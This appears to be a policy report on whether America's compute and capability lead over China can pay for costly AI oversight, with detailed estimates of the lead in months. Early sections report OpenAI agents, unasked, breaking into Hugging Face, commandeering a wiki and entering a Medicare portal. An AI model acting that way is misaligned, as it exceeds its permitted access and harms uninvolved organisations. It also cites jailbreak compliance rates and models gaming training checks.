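# Can a national lead in AI compute pay for costly oversight?

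## The argument that a lead can pay for oversight

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models. American companies have far more computing power, and their best models usually reach a given level of ability some months before the best Chinese ones. Several researchers, bloggers and company executives conclude from this gap that the US could spend money, computing power and time on supervising its AI systems properly and still stay ahead. President Trump and others reject that conclusion, arguing that a country in a race cannot risk slowing down.

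The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that operate a computer on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. In September the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development. Whether the US can slow down without losing its lead depends partly on how developers build these systems and how much it costs to check them.

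### Training a frontier model

The *frontier* means the most capable models available at a given date. A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that an algorithm sets during training. In the first phase of training, the network predicts the next fragment of each passage in an enormous body of text, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment likelier. In later phases, people or other programs grade the model's answers and its attempts at tasks such as repairing software, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour whatever earned good grades. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the process to growing a plant. A developer chooses the equivalent of the species, the water and the trellis,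 but cannot predict the exact structure that grows and struggles to explain it afterwards.

All this happens on specialised chips in data centres, and the computing power they supply is usually called *compute*. Developers use it to train models, run experiments on how to train better ones, and serve customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains in models' abilities to the quantity of compute. Better algorithms also help, though finding them takes compute too. Researchers combine the two effects as *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

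A country's lead in AI is usually measured in compute or in capability. A *compute lead* is the ratio of its AI compute to another country's. A *capability lead* is how many months earlier its best models reached the level that the other country's best models have now. The two don't always correspond, and in 2026 they seem not to. Anthropic puts American frontier systems at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, yet it also cites a study estimating that the US would have roughly eleven times China's compute if Washington tightened its chip rules. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to Chinese developers getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and to their use of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

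### Scalable oversight and its price

Training a model on grades works as long as the grader can tell good work from bad. Most people can judge a short summary, but few can judge a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics or fifty thousand lines of code written by an agent. A grader who rewards whatever looks right will train the model to produce things that look right. *Scalable oversight* covers the methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. In AI-assisted review, a second model points out possible faults in the work, and a person verifies them. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

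These methods use resources that a developer would rather spend elsewhere. The reviewing model runs on chips that could train the next product, and experts charge for their hours. A release waits until the review ends, and a developer who finds a fault may have to give up a training method that was making the model more capable. The total is usually called the *alignment tax*, which the EA Forum reference entry *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned (doing what its makers intend) relative to unaligned AI. In an explainer on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara stress that the tax goes beyond money and describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to build the unaligned kind. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the only choices are an unaligned system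 or none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between.

Where it lies matters a great deal, because a developer pays the whole tax and gets only part of the benefit. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, lists what OpenAI's agents did over the summer besides attacking Hugging Face. They took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI later notified more than a hundred organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Most of those victims had no say in how much OpenAI spent on supervision.

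Rivalry strengthens the incentive to skip the review, since a competitor that skips it reaches customers first. In *The Three Filters*, Alex Amadori argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its creator an insurmountable advantage over everyone else if it did not kill them, so the pressure to cut corners while developing it is extreme.

Anthropic applied a milder version of this reasoning to countries in May 2026. It argued that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, firms on both sides will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but Anthropic's evidence shows only that safety practice differs between the two countries, not that a closer race made anyone's practice worse. Anthropic notes that only three of thirteen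 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government testing centre, which found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The OpenAI incidents also happened while American models were ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests that competition among American companies may create enough pressure on its own.

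A developer might also overestimate what it saves by skipping oversight. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months by the autumn of 2026. If more supervision would have prevented some of these delays, a careless developer bears part of the alignment tax anyway. Nobody has yet shown how large that part is.

### The argument in four premises

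Stripped down, the argument that a national lead can pay for oversight runs like this:

1. The country leads its rival by a known margin.
2. The oversight costs less than that margin.
3. The margin will last long enough for the oversight to do its work.
4. Someone can make the developers pay for it.

If all four hold, the country can buy the oversight and still be in front when it has finished paying.

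The cost of oversight and the size of a lead can only be compared in a common unit, and the advocates do not agree on one. Some count compute and others count months. A cost of "2% of training spending" cannot be subtracted from a lead of "seven months" without a rule for converting one into the other.

A lead can also shrink while a country is using it. The *narrowing rate* is the number of months of capability lead that a country loses per calendar month, and it is negative when the lead grows. A government will want to keep a *reserve*, the part of its lead that it decides it must not use. The *spare lead* is what remains after subtracting the reserve and the expected narrowing, and only this part is available for oversight. Suppose a country leads by ten months, expects to lose two of them over the coming year and refuses to go below three. It then has five months available for oversight.

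America's lead belongs to companies that compete with one another. People speak of it as though the government owned it, so the premise about making developers pay is easy to overlook.

### Who has made the argument

The argument takes its vocabulary from a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. According to the EA Forum's summary, an alignment tax can be paid or reduced. Getting it paid means persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. Reducing it means speeding up work on the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, or making existing algorithms easier to align. The first approach leaves open where a competitor would find the slack to pay, and a national lead is one possible source.

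Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead could give a country time for safety work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly, an "intelligence explosion" that would bring severe safety problems. The US might then need to delay for six months during this period, or move a large fraction of its compute from improving models to alignment research. A country with a healthy lead, say two years, could give up part of it to do this, while a country only two months ahead would have no margin and would keep racing regardless. He dismissed an arms-control treaty as fanciful and saw a lead as perhaps the only hope.

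Two claims in Aschenbrenner's own essay weaken the plan. The first is that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained models from poorly guarded American companies, which would leave no lead to use for safety. The second is that in a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of mere months could be militarily decisive. If so, the six months he would spend on safety are worth the most to the country just when he wants to spend them, and a cautious government might decide to keep its whole lead in reserve.

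In 2025 Amodei wrote that export controls, which limit the sale of advanced American chips to China, could create a "security buffer". Democracies might spend part of a one- or two-year lead on safety work, mainly interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), before going on to truly powerful AI. Without the controls, he expected the US and China to get there at the same time, which would make any slowdown close to impossible. He thought scalable supervision belonged in training, but that interpretability should be kept out of it as an independent test, since a model might learn to satisfy any check used to train it.

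Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, which from 2025 means 2030 to 2035. He also thought that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it arrived that early, it would come three to nine years before the diagnostic tool, and a buffer of one or two years would be too short (own arithmetic, counting in whole calendar years). The buffer would be enough if Anthropic met its more hopeful goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, or if powerful AI came later. In a footnote, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down, even within democratic countries, given the money at stake. He thought a slowdown "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged.

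Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By September 2026 he judged that the case had changed. Citing the Hugging Face attack and the growing role of AI in building its successors, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The plan still depended on staying ahead, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips and stopping unauthorised distillation. Sweta Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins".

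### Scott Alexander's sum

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander made a different case in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He divides the race into compute, models and applications. He gives the US a tenfold advantage in compute, which he equates with a lead of one to two years, and argues that model quality mostly follows from compute. He thinks China's best chance is in applications. On his reading, China's strategy is to stay a year or two behind on models, by smuggling chips and copying techniques if necessary, while putting AI into factories, drones and public services faster than America does.

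Alexander then estimates the cost of what safety advocates were demanding. The leading American bills of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He guesses that these rules add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. If so, a country that could otherwise train a model ten times bigger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times bigger.

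Much of the essay is about what would damage the American lead more than oversight would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government allowed large-scale chip sales. A 1% difference is very small by comparison. He also worries that rules on ordinary users of AI would slow America on applications, where China is strongest. One example is Colorado's 2024 law requiring yearly impact assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions.

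Alexander thinks safety rules might even widen the lead. Measures that stop an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also keep Chinese spies from hacking in, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. A modest rule now could also prevent a panicked one after a disaster. He concedes that much stricter rules could slow the US substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage.

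### Two different claims

Alexander and Amodei both conclude that the US lead leaves room for safety measures, but they make different claims. Alexander's *cheap-rules claim* is that the safety measures legislators are considering cost so little that they barely reduce the lead. The *spend-the-lead claim*, made by Aschenbrenner, Amodei and later Parrack, is that the US can deliberately give up a substantial part of its lead in exchange for much more safety.

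The claim that the rules are cheap holds even if the lead is only fivefold, half what Alexander says. A 2% cost would then leave a 4.9-fold lead (own arithmetic, assuming that the cost comes straight out of training compute and that the rival pays nothing). Alexander also considers a much worse case, in which there are ten rules and each costs 10%. Together they would double the cost of training and reduce a tenfold lead to fivefold, which is a real loss but still a lead (own arithmetic, same assumptions).

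The rules would provide only modest oversight, though. They would have companies publish a policy and run a set of hazard tests, but none of the bills Alexander describes would oblige a company to pay for checking work that people cannot check unaided. His figure of 9.8 is therefore very little evidence about whether the US could absorb a six-month delay, or the use of debate and AI-assisted review on everything a model learns from.

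The spend-the-lead claim does address costly oversight, but it leaves far less room for mistakes. A country that moved half its compute from building models to checking them would cut a tenfold compute lead to fivefold (own arithmetic, assuming the rival does not respond and every chip is used equally). A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead and all of a six-month one. Trump's objection has force here because a country that has overestimated its lead could use it all up without noticing, though the objection has almost no force against a 1% cost.

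In October 2026, Parrack proposed *pacing* as a safer way for the US to use its lead for oversight. Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies put into it, while they continue to deploy AI. The US would risk its research lead of a few months but keep its much larger compute advantage of about nine to one. Even if its models were no better than China's, it could run about nine times as many copies of them. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls don't hold.

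Delaying releases may also shrink the lead less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese developers would go roughly six months without new American models to learn from, and the lead might hardly change. This assumes that Chinese developers learn mainly from released models, because stolen secrets would still reach them during the delay.

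### What a reader has to settle

The claim that the rules are cheap needs little support beyond evidence that the US has a large compute lead and that the rules will stay about as light as they were in 2025. The case for giving up some of that lead in exchange for costlier oversight needs more evidence.

- **What kind of lead is it, and how big?** Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks of Amodei's position which capabilities the US should lead on, by how much, and for how long. The compute ratio and the months of capability give very different impressions, and the conversion between them is uncertain.
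- **Is it shrinking?** NDTV reports that Chinese models have kept closing the gap despite export controls. Theft of a frontier model could erase most of a capability lead overnight.
- **What would real oversight cost?** The estimate has to cover methods that supervise work beyond human checking, and it should be in a unit that can be set against the lead.
- **How much must stay in reserve?** The answer depends on whether being a few months ahead is a convenience or, as Aschenbrenner feared, decides who holds military power.
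- **Who can make companies pay?** Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination among AI companies face legal obstacles and will need government support. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A lead cannot pay for anything if they are neither.

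## Measuring the capability lead in months

When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, people who follow the race disagreed about whether the US still had a lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the part of a website that users see. Until then, according to Axios, American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. That spring, the US government's AI testing centre had placed a different Chinese model about eight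 months behind.

K3's improvement over its predecessor accounts for only part of the spread. These estimates also use different tests and different rules for converting test scores into dates, and changing either can shift the estimated lead by several months.

### Turning scores into dates

The capability lead is the time since America's best models were at the level of China's current best. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) contrasts this backward-looking measure with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The forward-looking gap is much less certain because it requires a forecast. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did.

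Even the backward-looking gap is hard to measure. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a new Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two older American models. Counting from the release of the weaker American model overstates the gap, and counting from the release of the stronger one understates it. The alternative is to draw a trend line through the American scores and find when the line passed the Chinese model's score. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they also show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that a smooth line hides sudden breaks and could be unfair to K3.

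### Scoring models like exam candidates

All of these rules need a common scale. Models are rarely tested on the same set of problems, and a *benchmark* (a standard set of test problems) often becomes too easy within a couple of years. The best-known estimates in months therefore use a method from psychology called *item response theory*. A school that gives different classes different exams can't simply compare their marks. But it can estimate how hard each question is and how able each pupil is, then adjust both sets of estimates until they predict the actual answers as well as possible. Applying the same method to AI models and benchmark tasks gives each model a single ability score.

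In the simplest version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. It depends only on θ − δ, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. As scaling01 explains, Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty, meaning the ability a model needs to score 50% on it, and its slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A model can get an index score without being tested on every benchmark. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

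Using a single score means assuming that one underlying ability explains all the results. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a number somewhere in between, and readers can't tell from that number where the model is strong or weak.

### Epoch's seven months

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. This gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024.

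This estimate is a good guide to the usual gap between the two countries, but it isn't current. Epoch's data for it stop around December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Several have passed it since.

The table shows the more recent gap on three dates in the summer of 2026, based on Epoch AI's newer scores, dated 1 September 2026 (own arithmetic, treating scores within one point as equal). The shorter figure in each row is the time since the release of the first American frontier model that the Chinese model could not match. The longer figure is the time since the release of the last one it did match.

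| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Last US frontier model it matched | First US frontier model it did not match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 (18 Nov 2025) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 (11 Dec 2025) | 7.1 to 7.9 months |
| 16 July | Kimi K3, 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 (5 Feb 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 (5 Mar 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| 1 September | Kimi K3, 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 (5 Feb 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 (5 Mar 2026) | 5.9 to 6.8 months |

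The gap fell by more than two and a half months when Moonshot released K3. It then grew by a day each day for six weeks, because no later Chinese model in Epoch's data had beaten K3. Chinese developers presumably kept improving their unreleased models during that time, but a measure based on releases doesn't include that progress. Journalists and testing centres tend to estimate the gap just after a strong Chinese release, when it is close to its lowest point. Epoch avoids this bias by averaging the gap over every day.

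The scores are noisy too. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, about two and a half points either way, which is roughly two months at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year (own arithmetic). Small differences also matter because the rule has a sharp cut-off. If K3 had scored a quarter point higher, it would have counted as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, and its release-day gap would have been 2.8 to 4.4 months (own arithmetic, same assumptions as the table).

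Trend lines give steadier estimates. Epoch's trend line for the American frontier passed K3's score around 10 February 2026, five months before K3's release (own arithmetic). scaling01 fitted separate lines to each country's best models and found a lead of about six months. This estimate is longer because K3 scored above the Chinese line, so it describes Chinese developers' general position better than K3's.

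### How eight points can be four months or seven

Even when the scores are settled, the choice of rule for measuring the lead in months can nearly double the result. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This roughly compares China with the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch found an average gap of eight points and an average lag of four months.

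However, Epoch AI found in its September analysis that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that speed, eight points take 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months (own arithmetic, assuming steady progress).

Most of the difference comes from a statistical test that counts close cases in the follower's favor. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark scores. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, which can happen even when the open model's best estimate is lower. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

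About one month of difference remains. Companies don't improve their models at a steady rate, so dividing by an average rate won't reproduce the actual release dates. Epoch compares the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The lenient rule estimates how recently the follower might have been level with the leader, which helps a government plan for the worst case. The strict rule is a better measure of the capability lead, which depends on the level that Chinese models most probably have now. By the strict rule, open models trailed by six or seven months in early 2026. Epoch notes that the real gap could be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and companies with closed models don't always release their best work.

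### CAISI's eight months

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI, 2026). It used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed to the list in advance so that it could not pick tests based on the results. The two non-public benchmarks were a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

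CAISI then applied the simple version of item response theory and scaled the scores so that a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before DeepSeek's model, scored 1,260. If the formula describes both models well, the 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time (own arithmetic). CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

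By contrast, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI didn't dispute that the model did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. V4 Pro also beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, all three in mathematics and one in science, by one to five percentage points. But it lost by 14 points on hacking challenges, 16 on PortBench and 17 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The six-month difference between the two estimates therefore depends heavily on whether hard, unfamiliar tasks should count for more than exam questions.

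There are good reasons to doubt that the US led by exactly eight months that April. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas equal weight, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine benchmarks, so that one set of puzzles may have had a large effect on the total. CAISI also estimated the model's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench result, because CAISI keeps the test secret so that it doesn't leak into training data. The US government, which runs CAISI, is also competing with the country whose model CAISI was testing.

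The comparison with GPT-5 nevertheless looks sound. On the September edition of Epoch AI's index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. The choice of DeepSeek V4 Pro is weaker, because it was only the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0 on Epoch's index, four days before V4 Pro came out. Measured from K2.6, the American lead on V4 Pro's release date was between 5.2 and 6.5 months (own arithmetic, using the table's rules).

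CAISI's next estimate was shorter, at six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The estimate is not strictly comparable with the April figure, because CAISI had dropped a test of abstract reasoning from its benchmarks. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most, but the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's uncontaminated software test.

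DeepSeek and Z.ai both reported results that implied a lag at least four months shorter than CAISI's estimate. This doesn't prove that either company trained on the test questions, because a developer can, without cheating, choose benchmarks that favour its model or practise on public ones until its scores overstate its general ability. But a developer's published scores for its own model are weak evidence about the national lead, including when the developer is American.

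### What Stanford's 2.7% measures

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Its evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI reported this 39-point lead as 2.7%.

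Arena's ratings resemble the *Elo* ratings used to predict chess results. In the standard formula, a player who is d points ahead can expect to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games. For d = 39 this is about 56% (own arithmetic, assuming that Arena uses the standard 400-point scale), so people comparing answers from the two models would prefer the American one about 56 times in 100.

The 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, which isn't meaningful because Elo ratings, like the ability scores in item response theory, have an arbitrary zero point. Only the differences between ratings matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the American model would still win 56% of the time, but its lead would shrink to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points, the lead would become 8.4%, and neither percentage measures a lead in time.

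Converting the 39-point gap into months requires knowing how fast the leader's rating has been rising. Stanford HAI gives the top American rating as 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a rise of 98 points in 13 months. At that pace, gaining 39 points takes a little over five months (own arithmetic, assuming steady progress and ratings that are comparable across the period). The data are therefore compatible with a lead of about five months, which is within the range Epoch reports, although Stanford HAI summarised the gap as effectively closed.

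The conversion is rough because Arena is not a very good measure of a capability lead. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can adapt their models to the platform, so a high rank may partly reflect tuning to win votes. A deeper problem is that Arena relies on human voters, and most people struggle to tell which of two clear, plausible answers has the better proof or the safer code. Arena may therefore understate a lead in the kind of work that calls for scalable oversight.

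### Being ahead in one skill and behind in another

The lead also depends on which skill is measured. K3 topped Arena's front-end coding ranking, and scaling01 found that it matched the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so it was at least seven months behind.

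A similar pattern showed up when CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025. Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on one competition mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Part of the reason may be that mathematics tests at this level have become too easy. When every strong model scores above 90%, the test cannot show which one is much better.

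Cybersecurity is especially relevant to this question because governments are likely to worry most about falling behind in abilities with military uses. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American centre, CAISI, tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments.

One experiment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known security flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other experiment was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5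 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished in six and seven.

These are large differences in performance, but the two institutes did not convert them into months. They calculated K3's overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error. Their network also had no defenders, so the results show what K3 could do to a weak target more than to a well-run company.

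Two comparisons give a rough ceiling on the cyber gap. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both of the July experiments. If K3 was at least as good as Opus 4.6, it trailed by no more than about 5.3 months when it came out (own arithmetic, assuming that the ranking holds across both sets of tests). A big gap in ability can be a short gap in time if the leader is improving very quickly, which could reconcile this estimate with the score of zero out of 41.

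### Models that outsiders haven't seen

All of these estimates compare released models, but companies usually finish a model some time before they sell it. The blogger scaling01 points out that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month to the true lead. The blogger also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models when K3 appeared, partly because the legal position on releasing them was unclear.

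Costly oversight would apply to models during training and before release, so the lead that matters is the one between the best models inside American and Chinese companies, including unreleased ones. If American companies hold their models back for longer, the real lead is a month or two longer than the published one. But none of the estimates includes the delay at Chinese companies, and if it is just as long, the two delays cancel out. The US government could ask American companies how long they hold models back, but it would have to guess for Chinese companies.

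### How many months the US can count on

For released models in the summer of 2026, a lead of four to eight months is defensible, with about six as the middle. By Epoch's scores, K3 was roughly four months behind on the day it came out. The best Chinese model a day earlier was eight months behind, which is also CAISI's figure from April. Estimates near six months come from CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, Epoch's stricter rule for open models, and scaling01's trend lines.

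Claims that the gap is only a few weeks rest on narrower evidence. Some rely on a single skill, such as front-end coding, and others on indexes weighted towards everyday work, such as the one from the company Artificial Analysis, on which scaling01 put K3 less than two months behind. Those measures are sensible for a business choosing a model, but less useful to a government that wants to know whether its lead is large enough to let it slow down, because they give little weight to difficult and unfamiliar tasks.

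That government needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese companies would take to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models today. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic launched it but less than eight months after K3's release, and the uncertainty in the trend puts the second figure anywhere from about five to 11 months (own arithmetic from scaling01's dates). The blogger also used a preliminary score for K3 that was nearly two points lower than the one Epoch later published, so Chinese models could catch up sooner.

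The forecast assumes that Chinese developers would keep improving at the same pace after the Americans stopped. They might slow down if they rely on learning from American models, as ChinaTalk suggests by comparing them to a cyclist in a slipstream. The backward-looking lead gives a similar answer without this assumption. This makes it the better starting point for deciding how much oversight the US can take on, provided it is based on a broad set of tests, some of them private, and averaged over many days.

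Six months is a reasonable figure to plan with, but the plan should still work if the lead is only four months. The overnight drop in July shows that a country would get little warning.

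## How the capability gap has changed since 2023

Chow (2026) gave the popular account of the race, in which the American lead only shrinks, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published a few days after Kimi K3 came out. By Chow's account, some experts put the US three or more years ahead in October 2022, when Washington first restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The lead was down to months when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and K3 seemed to have cut it to weeks. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, one of the Chinese developers.

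The figures of years, months and weeks come from different people using different measures, so they don't establish how fast the lead is shrinking. If it were shrinking as fast as they suggest, it would be gone before anyone could use it for oversight. Estimating the rate requires applying the same measure at several dates, and the result depends heavily on the measure.

### Fourteen months in 2024, a few months since

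On Epoch AI's index, which gives the longest record on a single scale, the gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 was about four months behind by the same measure, because it outscored a model that OpenAI had released in September 2024 (own calculation from Epoch's scores).

This fall in the lag is the largest in the record, and part of it comes from measuring the gap in months. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the index, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 15 months later, scores 130. A Chinese model four points behind was therefore more than a year behind. The American frontier then sped up to 14 points a year, so a four-point gap came to about three and a half months (own arithmetic). The lag in months would have fallen sharply even if Chinese models had stayed exactly four points behind throughout.

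The period since R1 is more informative because the frontier has risen at a fairly steady rate. The table shows the lag for five leading Chinese models, measured from the date Epoch's trend line for the American frontier passed each model's score to the model's release (own calculation, assuming the trend line rises 14 points a year throughout).

| Chinese model | Release | Epoch score | Lag on release day |
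|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 2.7 months |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.3 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 7.3 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.7 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.1 months |

K3, which people took as proof that China had caught up, was further behind at its release than R1 had been at its own. The lag grew by about 0.13 months per month between R1 and K3, but shrank by 0.39 months per month between K2.5 and K3. Measured from January 2025, the lead is growing slowly, but at the rate since January 2026 it would disappear in about a year.

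The scores are too uncertain to give a rate for the shorter period. Epoch's 90% interval for K2.5 runs from 145.1 to 154.6, and K3's is about five points wide. Combining the two errors gives a narrowing rate from about −0.4 to +1.2. The same calculation for the 18 months from R1 to K3 gives a range from −0.3 to about zero. Both ranges are this report's own arithmetic and treat the errors as independent, which is a simplification because many models take the same tests. Revisions to the index add further error because the table has to draw on three editions. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in one edition and 146.5 in a later one, a difference of about 1.6 months.

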